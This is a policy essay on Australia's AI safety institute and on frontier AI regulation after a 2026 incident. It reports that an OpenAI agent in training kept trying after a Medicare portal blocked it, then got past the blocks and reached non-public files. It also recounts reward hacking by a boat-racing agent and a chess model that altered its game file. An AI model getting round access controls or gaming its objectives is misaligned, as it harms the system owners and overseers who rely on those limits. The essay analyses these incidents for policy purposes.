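Catastrophic-risk advocates wanted a body that would examine the most capable models themselves, regardless of who used them. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), published two weeks after the March 2025 letter, makes the case on national security grounds. It argues that deregulation in the United States had made AI companies less likely to address hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control at the source, so Australia needed its own experts and a place among its allies' institutes. Otherwise, it argues, Australia would depend on other countries for technical knowledge, and they might use that dependence as leverage.

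The article also explains why an institute was politically easier than a law. An American industry association representing Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's plans to regulate high-risk AI. An institute would not provoke the same complaint. The article supported an AI Act on its merits, but it also gave ministers a good reason, eight months before the National AI Plan, to create the institute and postpone the Act.

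A developer might, for example, give such an institute access to a new model before its release. Testers would ask the model to break into a copy of a hospital's computer network, first with the model's safeguards on and then with them off. The second result would show what the model can do, and the difference between the two would show how much the safeguards help. The testers would repeat the exercise, compare the model with earlier ones and report to the developer and the government.

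None of this works unless the developer cooperates. Good Ancestors considers voluntary disclosure unreliable, so it has asked for a law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety plans and the results of their own tests, partly to give the institute specific claims to check. The Human Rights Commission wanted something similar for organisations that use AI, and its proposed commissioner could have investigated a bank or department that would not explain the AI it used.

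The table compares the two designs.

| | AI Safety Commissioner, as proposed in 2021 | Institute that catastrophic-risk advocates wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Uses of AI, especially in decisions that affect human rights | Frontier models and the severe harm they might cause |
| Powers | Guidance, advice and occasional audits or investigations | Testing, backed in Good Ancestors' version by compulsory disclosure |
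| Independence | A statutory office, separate from government | Technical independence from other countries and from developers |
| Staff | Engineers, lawyers, ethicists and social scientists | Technical specialists, under a leader whom AI companies respect |
| Whom it serves | Regulators, policymakers, agencies and businesses, with special regard for marginalised people | The government, the public and allied institutes |

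Little in the table is contradictory. A large enough organisation could do both jobs, with one team testing models and another auditing departments. The difficulty is choosing which to do first when there isn't enough money for both.

### Two reactions on the same day

Ministers announced the institute on 25 November 2025, and both groups welcomed it within hours. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025) published comments from its co-directors, Nicholas Davis and Edward Santow. Davis said the new body's design should draw especially on "the experience of people most at risk" from faulty AI, and he wanted it to stay independent of vested interests. Santow said the new body would supply technical expertise to regulators and to agencies introducing AI tools, and he called government oversight of technology a key lesson of Robodebt.

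Michael Noetel, a University of Queensland researcher, wanted a narrower body. In the Australians for AI Safety release carried by EIN Presswire, he said that other parts of government already dealt with current AI risks and with adoption. He thought the institute's leader should be someone focused on frontier AI safety, "with credibility in Silicon Valley", because the institute would have to recruit scarce specialists and negotiate with companies for access to their models. His colleague Alexander Saeri wanted the institute to have enough money for computing power and a mission statement centred on frontier risks.

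The two sides disagreed about how broad the new body's work should be, though neither mentioned the other and nobody from the Human Technology Institute said that it should ignore frontier AI. Suppose the body has one team free for a month, which could either test whether a new model can attack a power station or check software that a department wants to use to assess disability support. Noetel and Saeri would clearly choose the power station test. Santow's remark about Robodebt is a reason to check the disability software.

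Noetel's argument about other parts of government is only partly convincing, because leaving present harms to existing regulators works only where a regulator exists and has staff who understand the technology. Australia has regulators for privacy, online safety and medical devices, and it makes sense for them to handle AI in those fields. But in 2025 it still had no body dedicated to monitoring automated government decisions, more than two years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended one.

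A similar argument works against frontier testing. The British institute already tests leading models and publishes some of its results, so an Australian team that repeats those tests may learn little, while no foreign institute is going to check an Australian department's software. But a government with no testers of its own would find it hard to judge whether another country's results were reliable, or to test for a danger that mattered more in Australia than elsewhere. This suggests keeping a small frontier team rather than devoting the whole institute to work that Britain does with far more money.

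### What $29.9 million can buy

The government gave the institute $29.9 million over four years, according to ABC News (2026), or about $7.5 million a year. Australians for AI Safety put the British institute's budget at £66 million a year, with more than 100 technical staff. At an exchange rate of about 1.9 Australian dollars to the pound, that is roughly $125 million, or 17 times as much in total and about seven times as much per person.

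Britain funds its institute unusually generously. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, reports in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026) that Singapore's institute gets around A$11 million a year and Canada's around A$50 million over five years. Australia's budget is smaller than either, but not vastly so. Weatherall adds that even the British figure looks small beside the US$19 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025.

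If each specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the Australian institute's whole budget would pay for 30 people, with nothing left for computing power. If the institute spent a third of its money on computing, travel and outside research, it could afford 20. Dividing them evenly would leave ten to study frontier models and ten to study everything else, from welfare software to chatbots that harm teenagers.

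The Australian institute also has a wider job than the British one. Britain's body, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, concentrates on malicious use and loss of control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan, directs the Australian institute to cover both "upstream" risks and "downstream" harms. Upstream risks come from what a model can do and how its developer built it, while downstream harms are what happens to people when somebody uses it.

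$29.9 million cannot pay for both bodies that advocates described. It could pay for a team that relies on British test results, runs a few tests of its own and answers technical questions from separately funded regulators. That would be useful and might serve both groups modestly. But auditing every federal agency's use of AI, as the Human Rights Commission proposed, would probably take most of the team's staff.

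People in the field wanted a much larger budget. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported on a Good Ancestors poll of 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Respondents liked the chance to do bold new work and learn from other countries' institutes, but worried that red tape would keep the best candidates from applying. According to the website Failure First, 77% recommended at least $25 million a year, more than three times the actual budget. Specialists often favour more money for their own speciality, so the poll is weak evidence of the right amount. Toby Walsh, who does not speak for the campaign, told the ABC that the institute's big challenge would be giving meaningful support and advice with the money it had.

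### The institute the government built

The institute became part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, as planned from the start. A heavily redacted briefing to ministers, cleared the day before the announcement, already proposed setting up the institute inside the department (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). Davis's request for independence from vested interests therefore came after officials had made the main choice about its structure.

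The department that houses the Australian AI Safety Institute also promotes AI, though it is not a vested interest in the way an AI company is. It runs the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to use AI. The institute describes the centre as a close partner that turns the institute's findings into guidance for the public. The Human Rights Commission and Sadler had both wanted safety kept separate from promotion. If the institute found that a popular product was dangerous, its staff would have to report the finding within a department that also wants people to adopt AI. A statutory commissioner could more easily publish it without the minister's approval.

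The government chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, as the AI safety body's first head. She had studied the ethics of military robots and, while working for the Queensland government, co-written a framework for assessing AI in government that became the national standard in 2024. In the air force she helped introduce an AI system on a patrol plane and described it as "a helper, not a decider". She had warned in a 2022 paper that letting AI make more of the decisions in war could corrupt the people who remained responsible for those decisions.

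CW wrote in *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* that choosing Conroy over someone from industry or with real technical expertise "sends a message about what the government wants from this role". Conroy was not an obvious match for Noetel's description, since little in her ASPI conference biography, *S. Kate Conroy*, suggests standing in Silicon Valley. But she doesn't fit neatly into either group, because her main subject, how to keep people in charge of dangerous machines, matters both to those who fear autonomous weapons and to those who want a human to check welfare decisions.

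The next appointments suited catastrophic-risk advocates better. Paul Salmon, whom Australians for AI Safety had quoted in support of its March 2025 letter, became the institute's research lead in July 2026. Other staff had worked at Google DeepMind and at the British institute. An agreement of 25 May also gave Conroy's institute access to British expertise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says that the two bodies will share information and research findings, and that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible. This may help an institute with so little money more than a modest budget increase would.

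### Charlton's two horizons

The speech *AI Safety Forum*, given in Sydney in July 2026 by Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, was the government's clearest attempt to define AI safety. Charlton divided it into two horizons. The near horizon includes children's use of chatbots, surveillance of workers, medical devices and automated decisions about welfare. The far horizon includes AI that acts with little supervision, AI that helps people make biological weapons, and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its designers did not intend.

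He explained misalignment with a boat-racing game from 2016. Researchers at OpenAI rewarded an AI player with points, expecting it to try to win the race. The player scored more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished. The reward had encouraged something different from what the researchers wanted. A more recent model, told to beat a strong chess program, altered the file that recorded the positions of the pieces.

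Charlton said that good policy should pay attention to both time horizons "without letting either one crowd out the other". This is a sensible answer to the distraction argument, but he also divided the work between institutions. He described near-term safety as consumer protection, regulation and good service design, then spent most of the speech on the frontier and "the institution we have built to help us understand it".

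The two projects he described in detail also concerned the frontier. In one, the institute and the national science agency, CSIRO, were studying how people can supervise very capable systems. In the other, with the Gradient Institute, it was studying what happens when many AI agents interact. The second project could matter to both groups. If thousands of landlords used agents to set rents, and each agent copied the others' increases, rents could rise across a city even though no landlord had agreed to fix prices and no agent had malfunctioned.

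At the same event, Conroy described a more even balance. According to Weatherall, she planned to work on both frontier risks and immediate harms, with attention to harms that affect the most marginalised and vulnerable people. That is close to what Davis had asked for. In April, the department had also held information sessions about the new body for unions, industry, community advocates and charities, but an information session is a limited way to influence it.

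By then the institute was doing much of what the Human Rights Commission had wanted from a commissioner. It advised policymakers, monitored trends and helped regulators understand AI. Charlton's statement that it works with regulators "without being a regulator itself" was close to what the 2021 report had proposed. But the institute had no statutory independence and no power to audit a department or company that refused to cooperate. No Act obliged it to consider marginalised people, so a later head could drop Conroy's plan. The government had also scrapped the permanent expert body that might have served as the advisory council the Commission proposed.

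Charlton also compared AI with aviation, saying that aircraft cannot fly without a safety certificate and that unaligned AI should not get into critical infrastructure. An aviation authority can ground an unsafe plane, but Conroy's staff could only advise others to act, which was the institute's main weakness from either group's point of view. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that the government proposed a separate AI safety regulator that November.

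### The July priorities and Finlay's objection

In a speech on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and new national standards. The Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) promised a list of "AI consumer safety priorities" in the coming weeks. Human Rights Commissioner Lorraine Finlay replied to the speech the next day in *Human Rights Belong at the Centre of Australia’s AI Future* (2026). She welcomed the office and the standards but wrote that "there is still an important element missing". She wanted human rights to be a central and explicit part of the government's AI agenda, which meant asking who bears the risk, who is accountable when something goes wrong, and whether people can understand and challenge decisions about them.

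The list came out on 20 July, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Finlay's article was therefore not a response to it, though her objection still applies. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five areas of work:

- legislate a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their services to prevent harm;
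- consult on a second round of privacy reform;
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum on AI and employment;
- examine consumer law on matters such as surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about customers to decide what to charge them;
- develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

Only the first of these commits the government to legislation. The others are promises to consult, pursue, examine or develop, and none of them is the institute's responsibility. The ministers mentioned the institute's work on frontier AI separately, as something the new priorities would build on.

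Human rights advocates had been asking for much of this for years, especially on privacy and automated decisions. Yet the ministers did not mention human rights or discrimination in their statement. They wanted government decisions to be "fair, accurate and transparent", which may demand less than human rights do. For example, a computer could accurately apply a published rule that ends a disabled man's help with washing. The decision would be accurate and transparent, and an official might call it fair because everyone gets the same treatment. Someone assessing the decision against human rights would also ask whether the rule itself was justified, given what it does to him.

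The disability insurance bill gave the ministers an early chance to show how seriously they took the last item on their list, but it became law a month later, before the promised framework was ready.

### What "AI safety" came to mean

Henry Fraser, a law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thought the government was using the word "safety" too broadly. In *Australia just outlined more 'AI safety' priorities* (Fraser, 2026), republished by IDM, he asked whether the plan was coherent and wrote that the priorities were mostly old policies that "sit uneasily under the umbrella concept of AI safety". The government had promised the duty of care and the privacy consultation in 2024, and the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended regulating automated decisions in 2023. Treasury had concluded in October 2025 that consumer law was basically adequate for AI, so it was hard to see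 why consumer risks had become a priority nine months later.

Fraser is right about the history, but an old policy can still make people safer. The duty of care could prevent injuries, and he called it a possible bright spot. His stronger criticism is that nobody had explained how the policies fitted together or who would make sure they were carried out. He wanted the institute to have more money, a clearer remit, greater independence, and the power to hold AI companies and users accountable. Human rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates could both support most of these changes.

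The word "safety" causes trouble because people use it for problems that need different solutions. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, it has failed to do what its user wanted, and better testing might have prevented the loss. A model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user wants, so the developer needs safeguards against that user. With surveillance pricing, a shop's software may work perfectly and charge a customer $20 extra because it infers that she is desperate. Testing the software would find no faults, so protecting her would take a law against the practice.

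In 2021 the Human Rights Commission combined "safety" and human rights in one office, mainly to protect people from harmful decisions. Saeri thought an AI safety institute had to focus on severe or catastrophic harm from frontier models. The July priorities were closer to ordinary consumer protection. All three uses of "safety" are legitimate, but a broad label lets a minister count a privacy consultation as progress on AI safety even if nothing has been done about models that could help make a virus. It also lets a minister cite frontier testing when asked about unfair welfare decisions.

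The Strategist's article had suggested following Britain and calling the Australian body a security institute. That would have made its purpose clearer and probably pleased Noetel and Saeri. It would also have left present harms entirely to other agencies, which in July 2026 still had no framework to enforce for automated federal decisions.

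## Rules for frontier AI after the Medicare portal breach

When ministers published those priorities in July 2026, nobody in the government knew that an experimental OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, while OpenAI was training it. The website was a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*, the portal blocked the agent several times before the agent found a way in. The agent reached non-public files and was able to write data to the internal server. Investigators have found no sign so far that it took anyone's personal information. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC, describes the portal's data as not sensitive and adds that the agent also got into other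 systems.

OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August, while checking its models for misaligned behaviour. On 10 September it emailed a generic government inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The message took a few more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese heard about it later still, and made the breach public that month. OpenAI apologised for the incident and its slow response, and a few days after the disclosure it postponed a new model's release over safety concerns.

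OpenAI therefore took at least a month to notice the break-in, and then between ten days and six weeks to tell anyone in Australia. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have known by 3 September at the latest, still at least two months after the break-in. For the government to learn sooner, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely.

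### Loss of control and failed accountability

The Medicare breach fits a warning Good Ancestors gave a year earlier, in 2025, about "unauthorised" agents, which do things their users never asked for.

By the standards of the charity's own expert survey, though, the damage was slight, and Albanese called the direct implications of the breach minor. The incident is good evidence that a capable agent will sometimes continue after a website denies it access, but much weaker evidence of how much harm such agents will do. It was also a loss of control only in a limited sense, because nobody has reported that the agent resisted a shutdown. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any moment, but did not know about the breach while it was happening.

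Human rights advocates have a different reason to care about the breach, though no patient seems to have lost any privacy. Since 2021 the Human Rights Commission has argued that an organisation should answer for what it does with AI as it would for what its staff do. If an OpenAI employee had tried to open the portal's private files, been refused several times and found a way round the refusals, police would have had a suspect. Under the federal Criminal Code, the basic hacking offence requires a person who intends to access restricted data and knows the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person, and OpenAI says its staff did not know.

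Nobody has tested that question in court. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that several Australian AI experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. In answer to a question from the independent MP Kate Chaney, the Australian Federal Police said they had not received a formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

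The government ordered a rapid review by its own agencies, accepted all 18 recommendations and released them on 10 November. The review treated the breach as both a technical failure and a failure of accountability. It recommended considering a requirement to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents within a set time. It also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for an AI developer whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs and Cyber Security, explained the purpose by comparison with firearms, saying that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

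Australia already has an offence like this for foreign bribery. Since September 2024, if an employee bribes a foreign official to benefit a company, the company is guilty unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a director knew. Under a similar offence for AI, the trial would be about what the company did rather than what a model intended. In the Medicare case, a court could ask why no software alerted an engineer when the agent kept returning to a site that had denied it access. Such an alert would cost little, so it would be hard to call the requirement unreasonable.

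As Information Age quotes it, the proposal is not limited to the most capable models. It might cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, which would also interest human rights advocates. But it is aimed at developers, so it would not affect a department that uses reliable software to carry out an unlawful policy.

The government has been less open about its own part. It has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed that Australia's cyber defences were very good, but an agent had found a gap in them. In October, officials also had to take down and urgently patch several other government websites after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

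### The joint committee

Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, and the committee asked for submissions by 14 September. That was four days after OpenAI's email, which was probably still passing between agencies, so any submission from either group is unlikely to discuss the breach. The October hearings, where MPs questioned OpenAI, were a better opportunity to raise it.

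The submissions Digital Rights Watch published that month appear to be for a Senate inquiry that began in May, not the joint committee's inquiry. *Submission to Inquiry into artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) appeared on 4 September, and *Submission to Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres Inquiry* (2026) followed three days later. Neither post names the committee, but both titles match the Senate inquiry. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026) lists the Senate inquiry's main subjects as the regulation of data centres, including the government's deals with global AI companies, and their effects on communities, industries, water and energy.

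Digital Rights Watch focused on data centres rather than the AI systems inside them. It objected to the industry's unprofitable, investor-led growth, its demand for data, and its distribution of benefits and costs. It also wrote that Australia was underprepared for the problems large AI companies were already causing, "let alone those that are to come". The submissions still matter for frontier rules because the Australian Labor Party government plans to regulate data centres and frontier AI through one set of standards. In its July release announcing the Australian Standards for AI, the government described them as building on its existing expectations of data centres.

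In Sydney on 8 October, Andrew Charlton outlined how the standards might work. According to the Russian-language *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), he argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies face competitive pressure, and that detailed rules go out of date as models change. He said the government could instead set a standard for a company's safety process and leave the company to find, test, report and manage its own risks. He compared this with the regulation of workplace safety, banks, critical infrastructure and parts of aviation.

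For example, a detailed rulebook from 2024 might have required developers to test whether a chatbot could help make a virus, without addressing agents that attack websites during training. A general duty to manage serious risks covers both. The weakness is that somebody in government has to be able to tell a good process from a well-written document. Banking supervisors can do this partly because they have long experience with bank failures, and no regulator has comparable experience with frontier AI.

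Four days after the speech, the committee sent early advice to Albanese. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing ABC News, reports that Jo Briskey, the Labor chair, and Jonno Duniam, the Liberal deputy chair, both signed the letter. They asked for independent safety audits of leading AI companies by experts who could access the companies' systems and would have to report the risks they found. Developers offering frontier models or agents in Australia would have to track incidents and report them by clear deadlines.

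The letter also called for monitoring the risk that people will use AI to develop biological weapons. Good Ancestors had argued for this since 2023, but the Senate committee had made no recommendation about it. The charity's persistence may have contributed to the change. But the letter also came a few weeks after Albanese disclosed that a frontier agent had entered a government system. That disclosure probably made other warnings about frontier models easier to believe.

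Another proposal could divide the two groups. The committee wanted companies that train frontier models in Australia to give early access to the Australian Signals Directorate, which protects government networks and also spies on foreign communications. Early access would help the agency find weaknesses before criminals do, which catastrophic-risk advocates have good reason to like. But it would also give very capable software to a surveillance agency before most outside researchers had seen it, and a group that campaigns on surveillance, such as Digital Rights Watch, has good reason to worry about that.

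### The 46 recommendations

The committee released its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, about three weeks after the government announced its plan. Piper Alderman notes that the report's 46 recommendations add detail on how the safeguards could work. The committee wants evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. Laboratories that train models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

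Giving outside evaluators access to training logs could make a large difference. A tester who receives only the finished model can check what it does when asked, but would not have seen the June break-in, which happened while the agent was still in training. An evaluator who could read the training logs might have noticed it. The public would probably support this access. In a University of Queensland survey that EIN Presswire reported in November 2025, only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

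But embedded evaluators are expensive. If Australia placed two at each of five laboratories, at $250,000 a year each, they would cost $2.5 million a year, excluding travel and computing. That is a third of the AI Safety Institute's annual budget. Fraser had argued in July that the institute could not afford the work people expected of it. The committee recommended more money for the institute, and its suggestion about the international network would let Australia rely on foreign evaluators for some of the work.

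Some of the report's recommendations could also appeal to human rights advocates. The committee called for a "proportionate, risk-based framework" for developing and deploying AI, which is broader than duties for a few laboratories. Other recommendations cover the federal government's use of AI in decisions and procurement, labels on AI-generated content, and the monitoring of workers. The committee asked the government to consider how chatbots that give legal, financial or mental health advice fit with the rules for those professions. It also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, where both groups could keep giving public evidence after the temporary inquiry ended.

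Senator David Pocock dissented, and the disagreement Piper Alderman reports is about copyright. The majority wanted companies that train models in Australia to pay for Australian content and negotiate with owners who are easy to identify, but it did not expressly say that companies must ask permission first. Pocock thought they should have to ask, and he opposed any scheme that would let a company use a writer's work unless the writer had opted out. He wanted no changes to copyright law for three years while the government enforced the existing protections.

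### Six duties and ten guardrails

On 10 November, after the committee's letter but before its final report, the government promised rules for companies that build frontier AI and want to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them. Piper Alderman found that each of the six proposed duties reflects a recommendation in the letter. The table compares the duties with the ten guardrails of 2024.

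| Guardrail proposed in 2024 | Closest duty announced in November 2026 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish an accountability process | Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Survives |
| 2. Identify and reduce risks | Identify and manage serious risks from models | Survives for serious risks |
| 3. Protect systems; manage the quality and origin of data | Keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Security survives; data management is gone |
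| 4. Test models and monitor them in use | Allow independent evaluation | Survives in part; no separate duty to monitor |
| 5. Let people oversee the system and intervene | None | Gone |
| 6. Tell users about AI decisions, interactions and content | None | Gone |
| 7. Let affected people challenge use or results | None | Gone |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | None, though published frameworks may tell customers something | Gone |
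| 9. Keep records so that outsiders can check compliance | None | Gone, unless the evaluation rules require it |
| 10. Carry out conformity assessments | Allow independent evaluation | Survives in a different form |
| No equivalent | Notify the government rapidly of incidents | New |
| No equivalent | Respond to updated standards and rules | New |

"Gone" here means the duty is missing from a short announcement. The government could still put some of these duties into the bill, and a regulator could hardly check a company that kept no records.

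The surviving duties mostly concern what happens inside a developer. The fifth, sixth and seventh guardrails, which would have helped people find out about decisions and contest them, have no counterpart among them. The November plan answers the question Lorraine Finlay raised in July about accountability, but only for a handful of companies, and it leaves her question about challenging decisions unanswered.

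The bigger change is who would have to comply. The 2024 proposal covered organisations that used high-risk AI as well as those that developed it. If a bank built a loan assistant with a frontier model, the guardrails would have required the bank to tell applicants about the assistant, let staff overrule it and give rejected applicants a way to object. Under the November plan, only the model's developer has duties. If the model works well but the bank has set it to reject anyone who has changed jobs recently, nobody has broken the frontier rules. Piper Alderman told its business readers that most Australian organisations would not be frontier AI companies and that the new obligations were not directed at them.

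This is closer to what Good Ancestors wanted in 2024 than the guardrails were, since the charity had opposed a single set of rules for everybody. *Mandatory Guardrails* also called on Australia to be "courageous" and use its regulations to influence the rest of the world. Albanese similarly called Australia a first mover, although the European Union and California already had duties for frontier developers.

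The Human Technology Institute had also asked for outside auditors. The rules would now subject frontier companies to independent checks, but not the banks and employers that the institute had written about as well.

Neither Information Age nor The Straits Times quoted the Commission, the Human Technology Institute or Good Ancestors on the day of the announcement. Reporters choose whom they quote, so this doesn't mean the three organisations were indifferent. Information Age did quote Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, who asked where the people qualified to test the models would come from.

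### Whether the new rules would have covered the breach

The new duties have a clear advantage over the old guardrails because they could cover models still in development. In 2024 the government wanted companies to test and certify systems before they reached the market and to monitor them in use. The agent that entered the portal was a prototype in training, so a company could have argued that the guardrails did not yet apply to it. The November plan attaches duties to the company instead of the product and mentions security at every stage of development, so an Australian regulator could ask what OpenAI does with a model that no Australian customer has used.

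The plan gives the regulator leverage over a foreign laboratory only if that laboratory wants to do business in Australia. OpenAI does, and it has something to lose because it is involved in building a massive data centre outside Sydney. A laboratory with no Australian customers or investments could send an agent into the same portal, and the regulator would have almost no leverage over it.

Australia's interest in data centres also complicates enforcement. The government hopes that companies will train their models in Australia because it expects this to give the authorities more "access and influence", according to Information Age. It may be right, but a minister who has spent years attracting a company's investment may hesitate to support a large fine against it. That is a reason to give the new regulator legal independence, though the announcement does not settle whether it will have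 any.

### The systems outside the rules

An article on The Conversation that November objected that everyday AI systems do most of the harm but fall outside the new rules. This is hard to dispute as a description of Australia so far. Robodebt harmed hundreds of thousands of people using arithmetic that no definition of frontier AI would cover, whereas the Medicare breach exposed some statistics. If the government had wanted to reduce the kinds of harm that had already been recorded, it would have started with automated decisions about welfare and disability support.

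However, governments can also choose what to regulate based on possible future harm. Before 2020, a government that ranked diseases by recent deaths in Australia would have spent very little on coronaviruses. Charlton argued in his July speech, months before the frontier rules, that the frontier requires governments to respond to risks they cannot yet fully prove, because by the time the evidence is undeniable it may be too late to get ahead of them.

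The more practical reply is that frontier rules fill a separate gap. A woman who loses a loan because of a biased program can already complain under discrimination law, even if the case is hard to prove. After the portal breach, nobody could point to a law that had clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia what its unreleased agent had done.

This is a convincing argument for frontier rules, but it doesn't justify leaving everyday systems alone, which the government had once agreed also needed attention. As Fraser pointed out, the guardrails would have introduced basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency in high-impact settings across the economy. He traced their end to May 2025, when Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as the responsible minister. Writing for his university, Fraser also complained that ministers had returned to relying on existing laws without acknowledging that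 this contradicted their earlier position. The November announcement changed the reliance on existing laws for frontier AI only.

Ministers can answer that the Australian Government's July priorities will deal with everyday systems. The digital duty of care could require a company to design a chatbot not to encourage self-harm, whether or not it runs on a frontier model. Stronger privacy law could limit what a shop or landlord feeds into a pricing program. The disclosures that the Privacy Act requires from 10 December help a little, though a paragraph in a bank's privacy policy does not tell a rejected applicant why she was rejected.

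Only the duty of care comes with a promise of legislation, and the framework for automated federal decisions is still in development more than three years after the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended it. By contrast, the promise of frontier rules came less than five months after the portal breach and only two months after OpenAI's email.

Politics could explain the difference even if ministers care no more about catastrophe than about rights. A foreign company had entered a government website and reported the breach badly, which is embarrassing and easy to explain to voters. The frontier rules would burden a few very large companies, nearly all of them foreign, while a law on everyday AI would affect thousands of Australian businesses and the government's own departments. Albanese linked his plan to public anger about AI in general. He said the recent American midterm elections showed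 that companies needed "social licence" to keep community support.

A stronger version of the objection is about the parliamentary timetable. If the bill arrives in 2027 with detailed duties for frontier companies and nothing about automated decisions, ministers may be reluctant to reopen the subject for years. Human rights advocates could ask for a second part of the same bill, covering organisations that use AI to make significant decisions about people. The government has said the standards will also cover other policy areas, so there may be room for it.

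### Thresholds, penalties and dates

The government describes frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. That description is adequate for a press release, but it would be a problem in a statute because the cutting edge moves. If a model can break into poorly defended websites in 2026 and twenty better models exist by 2028, the older model will no longer be at the frontier, even though it can still break into the same websites. A statute with a fixed threshold would still cover it.

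Piper Alderman lists computing power, capability and revenue among the tests the government might use. A revenue test would exempt small companies, even one that had built a specialised model with dangerous knowledge of viruses. California's law applies to developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above US$500 million. Australia could easily copy the computing threshold, but would need to revise it regularly because companies are finding ways to get more capability from less computing.

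The definition of an incident is just as important. California's mainly covers events that cause death or injury, or that raise the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach did no physical harm and might not have qualified. To learn of similar breaches, Australia would have to define an incident to include an agent entering a system without permission, even if it takes nothing of value. The rapid review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report near misses. These would help regulators learn from near misses, as aviation investigators learn from planes that almost collided. The law would still need to limit what companies must report, since an agent in training may try thousands of forbidden actions, more than a regulator could read about.

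The government has promised "significant penalties" without naming a figure. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $50 million fine equals about nine hours of revenue, while a fine of 2% of revenue would be $1 billion. Only the larger fine would be likely to change how the company trains its models. The government has also not decided whether directors could face penalties personally.

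Deciding how to treat a company that reports its own mistake is harder. The committee and the review both supported "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use the information a company gives them. Under the committee's final version, a regulator could not rely on a company's incident report to impose a penalty, but it could investigate independently and penalise the company for what it found. In the portal case, the regulator could not use OpenAI's email against the company, but it could use the portal's access logs.

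Such protection probably leads to earlier reports, because a company that expects to be fined for reporting a breach has a reason to look less carefully for one. It also makes accountability harder when the only good evidence is on the company's own servers. People whose records an agent had copied might reasonably feel that the company had gained protection by confessing. One compromise would be to protect only prompt reports. A company that knew of a breach in August and emailed a generic inbox on 10 September would then have to explain the delay.

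The promised rules have no start date. In October, UA.News reported that the government had aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and expected it to pass early in 2027. After the November announcement, Information Age reported that ministers would give more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the standards to Parliament in 2027. The bill has therefore been delayed by at least a few weeks, and companies will probably need time to prepare after it passes. Until the rules take effect, they will not require a developer to tell the federal government if another agent breaks into a government website.
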